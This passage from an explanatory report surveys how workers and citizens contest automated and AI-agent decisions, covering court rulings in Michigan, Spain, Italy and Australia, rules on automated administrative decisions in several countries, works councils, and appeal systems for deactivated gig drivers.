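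The state case went better for the claimant. The agency had told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and only later admitted its mistake and repaid him. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim money from the state for a breach of its constitution if no other adequate remedy exists, and that the repayment didn't end Bauserman's claim.

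Michigan settled for $20 million three months later, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money and will get back more than the state wrongly took, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). They are a small fraction of those the software wrongly accused. Some of the others had never paid anything, and some were excluded because the settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022).

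### When a public body may leave a decision to software

Michigan had no general rule on which decisions its software could make alone. Several countries outside the United States have such rules, but they differ on which decisions they allow.

| Country | When software may decide alone | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | When a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment | Officials must consider relevant facts she reports that the software would miss |
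| France | When officials can explain the result in detail and used no sensitive data, but never on an internal appeal | Notice that officials used an algorithm, and its main rules on request |
| Canada (federal) | At the two lower of four impact levels | An explanation and information about ways to challenge the decision |
| Australia | When a particular statute allows it | Depends on the statute |

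Germany has the strictest rule on discretion, in section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. If the clerk were a civil servant, an agent couldn't refuse her request on its own, because deciding whether the office can spare her in the afternoons would normally take judgment. The rule covers only formal administrative acts, so it probably doesn't apply to the shift swap. The duty to consider facts that the software would miss is relevant to the clerk's case, since no record showed her colleague's offer to cover for her. But the same Act lets officials omit the reasons for an automated decision if the circumstances don't call for them.

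French law focuses more on whether officials can explain the decision. On request, they must tell the person which data the software used, how it weighted the data in that person's case and how much the software contributed to the decision. If software alone made the decision and the notice doesn't mention an algorithm, the decision is void. These rules generally cover public employees too. The ban on sensitive data should prevent an agent acting alone from considering the technician's medical leave, and the ban on automated appeals means a second agent can't review the first agent's decision.

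In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that a public body can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval. A language model doesn't normally change itself between one request and the next, so an employer could argue that its agent complies. But the employer would still have to explain in detail how the model reached a particular refusal, and the experiments on models' stated reasons suggest this is difficult. It would have a further problem if a vendor replaced the model without asking, because it wouldn't have approved the change.

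Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments answer a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from one to four, based on the harm it could do. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision. Since 2023 the directive has also covered internal services such as personnel systems. Shift swaps would probably count as level one because their effects are brief and reversible, while medical leave could rank higher. This approach suits an employer with many kinds of request better than Germany's does, because a decision can involve some judgment and still matter very little. However, departments rate their own systems, and employees can't easily enforce the directive because it is a government instruction to departments rather than a statute.

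In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges on Australia's Federal Court held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind as well as to communicate it. A man with a large tax debt had received a computer-generated letter from the tax office stating that he could settle by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. After he paid, the office demanded more interest, explaining that the official responsible had never decided to waive it. The majority agreed with the office. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, because he thought the law had to adapt to machines making decisions without a person thinking about each one.

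The majority's view could hurt an employee whose request succeeds. If an agent approves the technician's leave and no official ever considered it, his employer might later deny having approved it. A refusal might not count as a decision either, so he could have nothing to appeal, though he could insist that someone decide. Many Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating the output of an authorised program as an official's decision. An employer that uses an agent without such a statute puts itself and its staff at risk.

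### Spain's ruling on source code

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court allowed the public to see more than the Italian judges had. Its *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The supplier enters an applicant's details and gets a green or a red flag, usually without reasons. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, asked for the source code because it believed the program wrongly rejected some widows. The government offered a description of how BOSCO worked but kept the code secret.

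The court ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. It held that the duty to give reasons also applies to automated decisions, and that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions are in the code. A description of what the program should do couldn't show whether BOSCO followed the law.

The government objected that publishing the code would infringe its intellectual property and help hackers. The court took both concerns seriously but found the public interest stronger. It noted that any program becomes somewhat easier to attack when outsiders can read its code, so if that were reason enough to withhold it, every public algorithm would stay secret. Scrutiny can also expose weaknesses before someone exploits them, and an authority can attach conditions to disclosure, such as a ban on sharing the code further.

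Spain's transparency law lets anyone request public information without giving a reason. A union could therefore ask for the code of a ministry's personnel software before any of its members had a request refused, which none of the individual rights to an explanation allows. The union might not get the code. The court relied partly on the fact that the state had written BOSCO itself and wasn't competing in a market, so a company that sells agents to ministries has a stronger claim to secrecy. BOSCO also decides who gets help with basic living costs, and a court might see less public interest in disclosing code that handles shift swaps.

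Source code would reveal less about an AI agent than about BOSCO. BOSCO's code contains the conditions for the discount, so a programmer can compare them with the law line by line. An agent's code mostly passes text to a language model, and even the model's internal numbers wouldn't show a reader why it refused a request. A union would learn more from the agent's written instructions and the list of records the agent can open.

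## What have labour courts, arbitrators and works councils decided?

Trade unions have won several cases over workplace software without seeing its source code. In the best-known case, three unions from the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued the food delivery company Deliveroo in Bologna over how it let riders book shifts.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Each Monday, riders booked work sessions for the following week, but Deliveroo opened the calendar to them at different times. According to the order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2020), the 15% of riders with the best statistics could start booking at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00. One rider, Antonio Prisco, testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the 11:00 group, 13 to 17 hours in the 15:00 group, and one or two hours in the 17:00 group.

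The statistics had two parts. A rider's reliability score fell if he booked a session and didn't log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of its start. His participation score depended on how often he was available at the busiest times, between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday. Cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could also lower his statistics. The software applied the same penalty whatever his reason, whether he had the flu or had overslept.

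Deliveroo replied that its riders were self-employed, that booking was optional, and that anyone who was ill or on strike could log in and turn down every order. Judge Chiara Zompì noted that riders would have to travel to the delivery zone to log in. That is unrealistic for someone who is ill, and the point of a strike is to stay away from work.

The judge found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. The employer doesn't have to intend the harm. Deliveroo's exceptions weakened its defence. The company corrected a rider's statistics if an accident kept him off consecutive shifts or the app crashed. It could therefore take reasons into account, and in her view it had deliberately chosen not to for illness, childcare or strikes.

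Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated the statistics. Such secrecy often defeats workers, but here it hurt the company. In a discrimination case, claimants only have to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. As Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo*, explains, the EU's top court has long accepted a lack of transparency as part of the evidence. (Frank was Deliveroo's name for its algorithm, although the company said that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics.)

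The judge awarded the unions 50,000 euros and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in a national newspaper. She couldn't order the company to stop using the ranking, because it had dropped it two months earlier. The riders got nothing for the shifts they had lost. An appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2023, according to *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook from NIdiL CGIL, one of the three unions.

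### Agents that don't ask why

The Bologna reasoning could apply to any agent that enforces a rule without considering people's reasons. An agent that refuses every late medical form treats a man who was in hospital the same as one who forgot. If the technician's form was late because of a disability, he could argue that the rule discriminates against him. Letting him type his reasons into a box wouldn't solve the problem if the agent can't act on them.

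But discrimination law has to protect the worker's reason. The Bologna judge treated joining a strike as an expression of personal belief, which Italian law protects. A worker whose form is late because the post was slow has no such protection. Employers can also justify many rules, and could easily defend one that requires a forklift certificate. Deliveroo offered little justification beyond the claim that its riders were self-employed.

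The clerk's position improved in September 2025, when the CJEU ruled in *Bervidi* that the ban on indirect discrimination also protects employees who care for a disabled child. An Italian station worker had asked for fixed hours to look after her son. The court held that her employer had to make reasonable accommodation unless the burden was disproportionate. The clerk would have to show that her parent is disabled and persuade a court that the ruling also covers employees who care for a parent.

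One critic objected that the Bologna judge had ruled against the ranking for harm it might do, without identifying anyone it had harmed. Fernández Sánchez replies that EU discrimination law doesn't require an identifiable victim. A union can therefore sue over a rule before any of its members dares to complain.

A Palermo court used similar reasoning in November 2023 against Foodinho, over the "excellence score" that had already led to a data protection fine. The court found that rewarding work at high-demand hours disadvantaged disabled people, older riders, carers and Jews who observe the Sabbath, and that the penalty for missing a booked shift punished strikers. It rejected the unions' claim that the app's facial recognition discriminated by origin. The court ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination, consult the unions on a plan to undo its effects and pay them 40,000 euros. Foodinho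 had objected that only eight of its Palermo riders belonged to any of the three unions (Tribunale di Palermo, 2023), but the unions could still sue.

### What Italian employers must tell unions

Since 2022, all Italian employers, not just platforms, have had to explain certain automated systems to individual workers and unions. But a 2023 amendment limited this duty to fully automated systems, so it may not cover an agent that only advises a manager.

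Unions can enforce the duty to provide information through a fast court procedure against anti-union conduct. In 2023, judges in Palermo and Turin ordered Uber Eats and Foodinho to hand it over. One company argued that it had already informed its workers, but the court held that the union has its own right to the information in addition to theirs (Bollettino ADAPT, *Obblighi informativi in materia di algoritmo e condotta antisindacale*). According to the Tribunale di Torino (2023), Foodinho emailed its explanation to the unions the evening before the hearing and then asked the judge to close the case, but the judge found the explanation too vague.

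In December 2025 the Palermo court ruled that Foodinho still hadn't disclosed enough, NIdiL CGIL reports. The company had to explain how much each factor counted, how the factors interacted and whether any outweighed the others, though it didn't have to reveal its formula. With this kind of information, a union could find out, before a personnel agent refuses anyone, that the agent counts sick days against people. But Foodinho was still withholding it two and a half years after the court's first order.

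### Dismissals based on software records

A refused request can lead to dismissal, for example if the technician has his operation anyway. In many countries the employer must then justify its decision, but what it must prove varies.

Under the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), a British employer that dismisses a worker for misconduct needs a genuine belief in the misconduct, reasonable grounds for that belief and a reasonable investigation. It doesn't have to show that the worker did what the software recorded, so a dismissal that follows a proper investigation may pass the test even if the activity log later turns out to be wrong. A manager who dismisses someone over a log without checking it or hearing the worker will probably fail the test.

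In Australia, an employer that alleges misconduct generally has to prove that it happened. In *Cheikho v Insurance Australia Group* (2023), an insurer examined the keystrokes of a consultant who worked from home, then dismissed her. According to the records, between October and December 2022 she started late on 47 days and did no work on four. She disputed the data but couldn't explain them, and the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, upheld the dismissal.

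A Canadian tribunal also accepted software records in *Besse v Reach CPA* (2023), after testing the worker's explanation against them. The worker, an accountant, said she had spent her unrecorded hours working on paper copies. The software logged printing too, and those records showed she couldn't have printed enough documents to account for the time.

Both workers could at least see what they had to answer, but detailed records can also be wrong. The British Post Office relied on shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting software to end the contracts of people who ran its branches. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls.

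In Germany, how an employer collected its evidence can also matter. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to consider records from a keylogger that an employer had used without specific suspicion. In 2023, however, it let an employer rely on footage from a visible camera at a factory gate, which allegedly showed a worker leaving before his shift, even if the recording broke data protection rules. A worker therefore can't assume that a data protection breach will save his job.

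Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a good reason. Union contracts usually require "just cause", and an arbitrator chosen by the union and the employer decides whether the employer has proved it. Many arbitrators use seven questions that Carroll Daugherty set out in *Enterprise Wire* (1966). They include whether the employer investigated fairly before punishing the worker, whether it had substantial evidence, and whether the penalty suited the offence and the worker's record.

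Arbitrators have long accepted attendance systems that automatically give points for each absence, as long as employers apply them consistently. A door log shows only that the technician was away, but an arbitrator can also ask whether the technician should have been on leave. A reviewer under California's SB 947 might never consider that question. Many awards stay private, so it is hard to say how arbitrators treat evidence from newer AI systems.

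If its contract covers leave or shift swaps, the union can file a grievance over the refusal itself, without waiting for a dismissal. Arbitrators generally expect employees to obey an instruction first and challenge it afterwards, unless obeying would be dangerous or illegal. The warehouse worker should therefore work her Saturday while the union argues about the certificate. She will lose the day off, but she won't give the company a reason to discipline her.

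### Amazon's letter to the labour board

It can be difficult to establish who made a decision, even when the employer itself describes the process. *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019) describes a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent to the National Labor Relations Board in 2018, after a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore complained to the board. The lawyer wrote that the company had dismissed "hundreds" of people at that site for low productivity in about a year, and that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors".

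The letter also said that managers could stop a warning if they accepted the worker's explanation, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Amazon denied that any system dismissed people automatically. It said the lawyer's statements were wrong and that it was trying to correct the record with the board. It confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 workers had left the site for reasons related to productivity. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

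An employer has reasons to describe the same process differently in different disputes. It can answer a claim that a manager dismissed a worker out of spite by saying that software applied one standard to everybody, but if the worker claims that software dismissed him, it helps the employer to say that managers can intervene. Figures on how often Amazon's managers overrode the system would be better evidence than either statement.

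### Appeals against deactivation in Australia and Seattle

Australia has one of the most developed appeal systems for people who work through apps. Since February 2025, the Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) has set out what a platform should do before it deactivates someone who has worked through it regularly for at least six months.

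The platform normally has to warn the worker first. If the problem continues, it sends a preliminary notice that gives the reason and a reasonable time to respond. The worker can reply in writing or ask to discuss the notice with a platform representative, and can bring a union official or another supporter. A human must consider the response, and the platform must make any further enquiries that are reasonable in light of it. The platform can send a final notice only after these steps. The worker has 21 days to take the case to the Fair Work Commission, which can order the platform to restore access and repay lost earnings.

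The code favours platforms in three ways. They can suspend a worker during the process, and they don't have to follow any of it in cases of serious misconduct. They can also treat a customer's complaint as established if it would justify deactivation and the worker's reply doesn't adequately answer it. A driver who has to prove that nothing happened in his car will find that standard hard to meet.

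Workers have still won several of the early cases. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission considered the case of a driver who had made about 22,000 deliveries and had Amazon's highest rating, "Fantastic". A customer complained that Bandameeda had entered the house to leave a parcel. Bandameeda said a man inside had told him to. The customer told Amazon that his mother might have been at home, then asked it to stop investigating.

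Amazon gave Bandameeda 48 hours to respond or request a discussion. He replied in less than two hours, offering his wife and a friend as contacts because he found it difficult to write in English. Amazon called neither and sent its final notice 21 hours after the first. The Commission treated his email as a request for a discussion and found that Amazon had broken the code. It also heard that Amazon had reversed six of his earlier "defect notices" after he appealed. Amazon argued that he had committed serious misconduct, but after he had waited eight months, the Commission ordered it to reactivate him and pay his lost earnings.

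In the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber had deactivated a driver after passengers accused him of threatening them with a baseball bat. He said they had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. Uber reactivated him after six weeks, just before it had to file its response. It conceded that it couldn't show the deactivation was fair, but argued that no remedy was left to order. The Commission disagreed, because a platform could otherwise reactivate people at any point in a case and "deny meaningful redress", as quoted in *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025), a statement from the driver's union, the TWU.

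Uber Eats removed a courier over low customer satisfaction ratings but couldn't show the Commission that it had followed the code, according to Fair Work Mate's *2025 FWC 2275* (2025). Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) describes a driver who lost his case because Uber had complied with the code. Two passengers had complained that he asked for payment outside the app.

Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, covers delivery and other app-based workers, but not ride-hailing drivers, who are covered by state law. Companies must normally give 14 days' notice, investigate fairly, have a person review each deactivation and show the worker the records it was based on. They may not deactivate anyone solely because of average customer ratings. The worker has 90 days to challenge the decision, and the company must reply within 14 days. Until June 2027, the city's labour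 office enforces only the procedural rules and doesn't decide whether a deactivation was justified. Uber and Instacart sued to block the ordinance, arguing that it restricts free speech, but in 2025 a federal appeals court declined to suspend it.

Neither system covers a refused shift swap, but both show that a company with many thousands of workers can be required, at least for its most serious decisions, to give reasons and have a person consider the worker's reply.

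### Works councils in Germany and France

German employers often need consent from a works council, which employees can elect, before they can switch on a personnel agent. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act lists the matters that require this consent, including general rules on holidays, the start and end of the working day, and technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies the monitoring rule to any technology that can be used this way, whatever the employer's purpose. The rule would almost certainly cover an agent that logs each employee's requests.

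If the works council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore bargain for terms such as a human decision on every refusal, or no access to sickness records. It can also call in an expert at the employer's cost when it has to assess AI.

Section 87 covers the dates of one person's holiday if she and her employer can't agree. The works council could take up a single refused week in August, and the committee could settle it. Few other laws offer a binding outside decision on such a small dispute. The clerk's earlier starts may not qualify, because the section otherwise generally doesn't cover arrangements that concern only one employee.

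Employers don't always need the works council's consent. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it in a browser through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did. An AI agent that handles personnel requests is different because the employer runs it and keeps the logs.

French employers with at least 50 staff must consult their works council before introducing new technology, but they can go ahead once the consultation ends, even if the council objects. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had begun a "pilot" before the consultation was over. Staff were already using the tools, so the judge treated the pilot as a first stage of the rollout rather than an experiment. The company also had to pay the works council 5,000 euros.

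### Agreements that require a person

Unions can also negotiate rights that the law doesn't give. The Teamsters' contract with UPS, the American delivery company, bars UPS from dismissing a driver solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. For other offences, UPS needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence. The exception is important because an employer can often describe a discrepancy in a worker's records as dishonesty.

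Spain's 2021 national agreement for bank employees is more relevant to routine requests. It gives staff a right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, except where the law allows them. Staff who disagree with a decision based solely on algorithms can ask for people designated by the bank to intervene. The clause doesn't require the decision to have a significant effect, so a bank clerk who is refused a day off may have a right to human review that the GDPR wouldn't give her. But the decision must still be solely automated, and if a manager clicked "confirm", there could be the same dispute as under Article 22 about whether it was.

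### What a group can do that one worker can't

A collective challenge is most useful against a bad rule. If the agent applies the wrong limit to client dinners, for example, each salesperson sees only their own refusal. A union can collect the refusals, find the pattern and get the rule changed for everyone, without naming members who are afraid to complain.

It is less useful for an urgent problem that affects one person. The technician needs someone to read his hospital letter before the operation, but a court order against the company's policy on late forms could come years too late. A worker's representatives may also have other priorities. A works council might accept a strict staffing rule because most employees don't want to cover the clerk's afternoons, and a union with limited money can't take every grievance to arbitration.

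Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council. Workers without either usually have to challenge a refusal themselves.

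## Do workers contest automated decisions, and what stops them?

To get a wrong refusal corrected, a worker first has to notice the mistake and work out who or what made it. She then has to learn the reason, decide that complaining is worth the trouble, file the complaint and get an answer. She can give up at any of these steps.

Nobody seems to have published how many refused leave requests or shift swaps workers challenge. The OECD surveyed managers about their software and did not ask workers about their complaints. The best figures are for ride-hailing drivers who lost their accounts, because a few American cities and states have set up appeal systems for them.

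### Amazon's leave system

In October 2021 The New York Times published an investigation into how Amazon handled leave, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents. Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma with a newborn, had noticed that $90 of her $540 pay was missing. She reported it, but the mistake kept happening, so she emailed Jeff Bezos. Amazon then investigated and found that it had been underpaying people on leave for at least a year and a half, possibly at as many as 179 other warehouses.

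Jones had taken accounting classes, which may have helped her spot the error. If other workers had complained before her, nobody had traced their complaints to the cause.

Amazon dismissed some workers with medical problems after attendance software wrongly marked them as absent. Doctors' notes were lost in the company's databases. Workers who phoned about their leave went through automated menus to overloaded staff in Costa Rica, India and Las Vegas. The leave system was a patchwork of programs that often didn't exchange data, so these problems could occur without AI.

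Amazon said at the time that it was repaying workers and fixing the system, but it is hard to tell from outside how far it has succeeded. New York in 2022 and New Jersey in 2025 accused the company of forcing pregnant and disabled warehouse workers onto unpaid leave instead of accommodating them. Amazon denied the New Jersey allegations. According to New York's complaint, site managers could overrule Amazon's accommodation consultants, so the alleged problem was a human decision. The disabled corporate employees who wrote to executives in 2025 blamed automated systems. These allegations concern accommodation, not pay during leave, so they don't show whether the faults of 2021 persist.

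### Noticing a mistake, and knowing who made it

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon's warehouse workers. Cheon followed three of the workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers from 16 American warehouses. Amazon's scanners measure the time between items, and the system records a gap of more than a few minutes as "time off task". Some workers had to guess how this tracking worked. One began to wonder about it only when managers told him in his first week how many packages he had handled.

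Another worker assumed the computer tracked everything. When she moved to a job carrying empty containers, she asked why nobody scanned her badge any more, and her manager explained that managers entered that work by hand.

Indian gig workers mistook algorithmic decisions for human ones. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers around Delhi and in Bengaluru, along with 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Algorithms largely allocate the work and set the pay, but when asked who made these decisions, workers named a supervisor, a team leader, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore".

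The workers were partly right, since people choose the rules that the software applies. But someone who thinks her supervisor refused her request has no reason to ask for human review of an automated decision. She may instead try to persuade a supervisor who can't change the result. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this belief is. Employees who type their requests to a chatbot are less likely to share it.

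Workers may not contest a decision that they don't recognise as a refusal. Several American cities and states make employers pay extra for changing a schedule at short notice, usually with an exception for changes the worker wanted. Lynn and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, interviewed 38 people, including regulators, defence lawyers, scheduling managers and workers, about such laws. They describe software screens that waived the extra pay by default and hid the worker's consent in dense text. Managers also chose the reason the software recorded for a change. A worker who taps "accept" can therefore lose money without noticing, and if she complains later, the record will suggest that she agreed.

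### Finding out the reason

Drivers often learn that they have lost their account when they try to log in. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, analysed nearly 350 surveys of deactivated New York drivers. Among them, 70% of those removed by Uber and 76% of those removed by Lyft said they had received no warning (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*).

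*Fired by an App* (2023), a California survey of drivers, found that two-thirds had lost access to an app at some point. The Root reports that 30% said they never got a legitimate reason. Some of them may have received a reason they disagreed with, so the share who got no reason at all is probably lower.

Workers may be given a reason that is too vague to contest. A driver who is told only that his insurance certificate looks fraudulent, for example, doesn't know what to send instead. In Chicago, companies blamed false information or documents for just under 20% of deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% in the first part of 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026). The city's data don't show how many of these accusations were mistaken. One driver whom Uber had wrongly removed credited ABC7 with getting her back to driving.

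Workers in Britain and the EU can ask for their data, but they may not be able to use what they get. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with 258 British Uber drivers who had requested their data through the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, and the researchers had to build software to make them readable. They combined data from 1.5 million trips and found that most drivers earned less per hour after Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, a pattern no driver could have established from their own files.

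### Deciding whether to complain

The Amazon workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed could usually correct a false record only by persuading a manager. One said that his explanations had "varying levels of success", because some managers believed him and others told him it was his fault. The system once recorded another worker as on break for an hour while she was working. She felt lucky to have a decent relationship with management, because the same error could cause trouble for other people. One worker said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant dismissal.

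Many workers found it easier to fool the system than to contest its decisions. They asked a friend at the next station to scan an item for them during a toilet break, or logged out for five minutes in the hope of getting a shorter route. Few complaints at a warehouse may therefore mean either that its records are accurate or that workers have stopped trying to correct them. The researchers recruited people from online forums, who may be unusually interested in such tricks.

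Fear also keeps workers quiet. One interviewee told Kumar and Narayanan that platforms had deactivated workers after they raised concerns or joined protests. Another said that managers control the WhatsApp groups where workers can complain, and can remove anyone who does. Drivers in Seattle told researchers that worries about deactivation made them less willing to report dangerous passengers (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*).

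Sometimes it is sensible not to contest a decision. The warehouse worker needs an answer before Saturday, and the salesman might reasonably decide that 60 euros isn't worth an argument with the finance department. But if no salesperson objects, the wrong meal limit stays in place.

Workers who successfully contest a decision may still face the same problem again. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told city officials that drivers often lose their accounts again soon after getting them back, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Extent of driver deactivations and reactivation challenges* (2024). Similarly, the warehouse worker's next swap could be refused if her supervisor approves this one without updating her colleague's certificate.

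### Filing the appeal

All the Indian workers brought up the app's chat support when discussing the technology. It worked well for urgent problems during a delivery, such as reaching a customer, but badly for disputes about pay, penalties and blocked accounts. Workers complained of missing deadlines, poor answers and decisions without reasons. Before the pandemic they could visit a local office, but platforms have since cut staff at these offices and rely more on chatbots.

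American drivers have similar complaints. The Action Center on Race and the Economy, an advocacy group, surveyed 727 deactivated drivers and put "chatbot hell" in the subtitle of its report, *Driven Out By AI*. California law has required an appeals process for drivers since voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020. But in April 2026 a drivers' organisation sued Uber, alleging that it ignores this requirement, according to Wallace (2026), in *USA*. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

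An appeal system may also exclude the people who most need it. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, drivers can appeal if they lose access for three days or more, unless the reason was fraud, assault, harassment or driving under the influence. Protecting passengers is a good reason to act fast on such accusations, but a weaker reason to deny an appeal afterwards. If fraud accusations are as common in Washington as in Chicago, the exclusion could affect many drivers.

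Even drivers who can appeal have to prove what they lost. In Washington, drivers can recover pay for a wrongful deactivation, based on their earnings over the previous 12 weeks. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) found that staff at the drivers' union needed two to three hours per case to prepare a report of lost earnings, partly because they copied figures from screenshots. The researchers built a tool that could prepare the report in about two minutes. In three months, 178 drivers signed up, though security warnings from the platforms frightened some. Drivers without a union would have to do this work themselves while they aren't earning.

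Formalities stop some claims. Australia's Fair Work Commission dismissed a driver's case after he sent an incomplete form, didn't pay the fee and didn't answer its messages, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by Simarjot Kaur* (2026).

AI may make filing claims much easier. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports a significant increase in workload, more people representing themselves and a significant impact from generative AI tools. According to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims 'placing strain'*, the commission's general manager said people bringing unfair dismissal claims had little or no experience of workplace law and were "often informed by content generated by AI". He called the growth unsustainable.

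These claims are mostly about ordinary dismissals, and nobody has shown that AI makes them more likely to succeed. But an employer whose agent refuses requests in seconds should expect workers to produce appeals almost as fast. If the same few people have to answer the appeals, a worker with an urgent case could wait longer than before.

### How often appeals succeed

*Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study, examines Seattle's first appeal system for ride-hailing drivers. It uses the centre's case records, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. Yoon-Hendricks reports the study's main results, and Khafagy gives two conflicting figures for New York. The table also includes two American health insurance figures from KFF, a health research organisation, because insurers have to report how many people appeal.

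| Decisions | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle drivers' deactivations, July 2021 to January 2023 | 1,420 cases at the city's centre | About 80% of drivers with union help |
| New York drivers' deactivations, survey published in 2025 | 154 surveyed Uber drivers | About 5% |
| New York drivers' deactivations, Independent Drivers Guild's count for 2024 | More than 4,000 | 90% of cases opened |
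| Health insurance bought through HealthCare.gov, 2023 | Under 1% of denied claims | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before treatment, 2023 | 11.7% of denials | 82%, at least in part |

Seattle's figure is the most reliable of those on drivers, but it doesn't mean that 80% of deactivations were mistakes. More than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy of a document instead of the original. It may be correct to block drivers whose licences have expired and then unblock them once they renew. Lyft objected that the researchers left out drivers who had used other ways to request a review.

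Drivers who got their accounts back waited a median of 111 days. One of them, Anwar Abdella, lost his Uber account after passengers attacked him in September 2022. The police dropped the case against him soon afterwards, but Uber didn't restore his account until August 2023.

The Seattle records also showed that companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. From this pattern, which no single appeal would have shown, the researchers concluded that companies were removing drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved.

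The two New York figures probably describe different drivers. A drivers' union conducted the survey to collect the experiences of deactivated drivers, so those who had quickly returned to work were less likely to take part. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, counts only the cases it opened and may have turned away hopeless ones. Uber says that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers permanently lost access in the first half of 2025. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* estimates that this was about 1,500 people. At that rate, Uber would permanently deactivate about 3,000 drivers a year, fewer than the 4,000 reinstated, so many of the guild's cases were probably temporary blocks, which are easier to reverse.

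New York may eventually provide better evidence. In 2026 its City Council voted 46 out of 51 to override a veto of a bill against unfair deactivations, according to amNewYork's *Uber, Lyft drivers celebrate as City Council overrides Adams' veto*. The bill proposed an appeal panel and would require companies to prove a valid reason for a deactivation, according to Work-Bites' *NYC Taxi Union Calls for Law to Stop Unfair Firings*. Uber has challenged the law in court.

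Seattle has gone further in collecting figures. Its newer law for delivery and other app-based workers requires companies to report how many people they deactivate and reinstate, and how challenges end, according to the guide from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025). Such reports would cover people who never asked the city for help. The public numbers so far are small. In *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, the office says that 249 workers had asked about the law since January 2025 and that its staff had helped over 30 return to work.

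People who never appeal are easier to study in health insurance. For every 100 requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 and won about 10. People probably appeal the worst mistakes first, so the other 88 denials should contain proportionally fewer errors. But if even a fifth of those were wrong, that would be about 18 mistakes, nearly twice as many as the appeals corrected.

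Insurance appeals are only a rough comparison for appeals at work. Doctors' offices file many insurance appeals, whereas a worker usually has no professional to help her. A patient may also have thousands of dollars at stake, and she doesn't risk being given worse shifts for appealing, as a worker might. These differences suggest that workers would formally appeal minor refusals even less often than patients do. But a worker can explain the problem to her supervisor, and if he fixes it, appeal statistics won't include her complaint.

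### What makes a refusal feel fair

Whether workers complain also depends on how fair the process seems to them. Binns and colleagues cite research in which workers found algorithmic managers less fair and trustworthy than human ones. A 2018 online experiment by Min Kyung Lee suggests that perceived fairness depends on the type of decision. Participants read about decisions attributed to either a manager or an algorithm. They found both equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but the algorithm less fair at hiring people and evaluating their performance.

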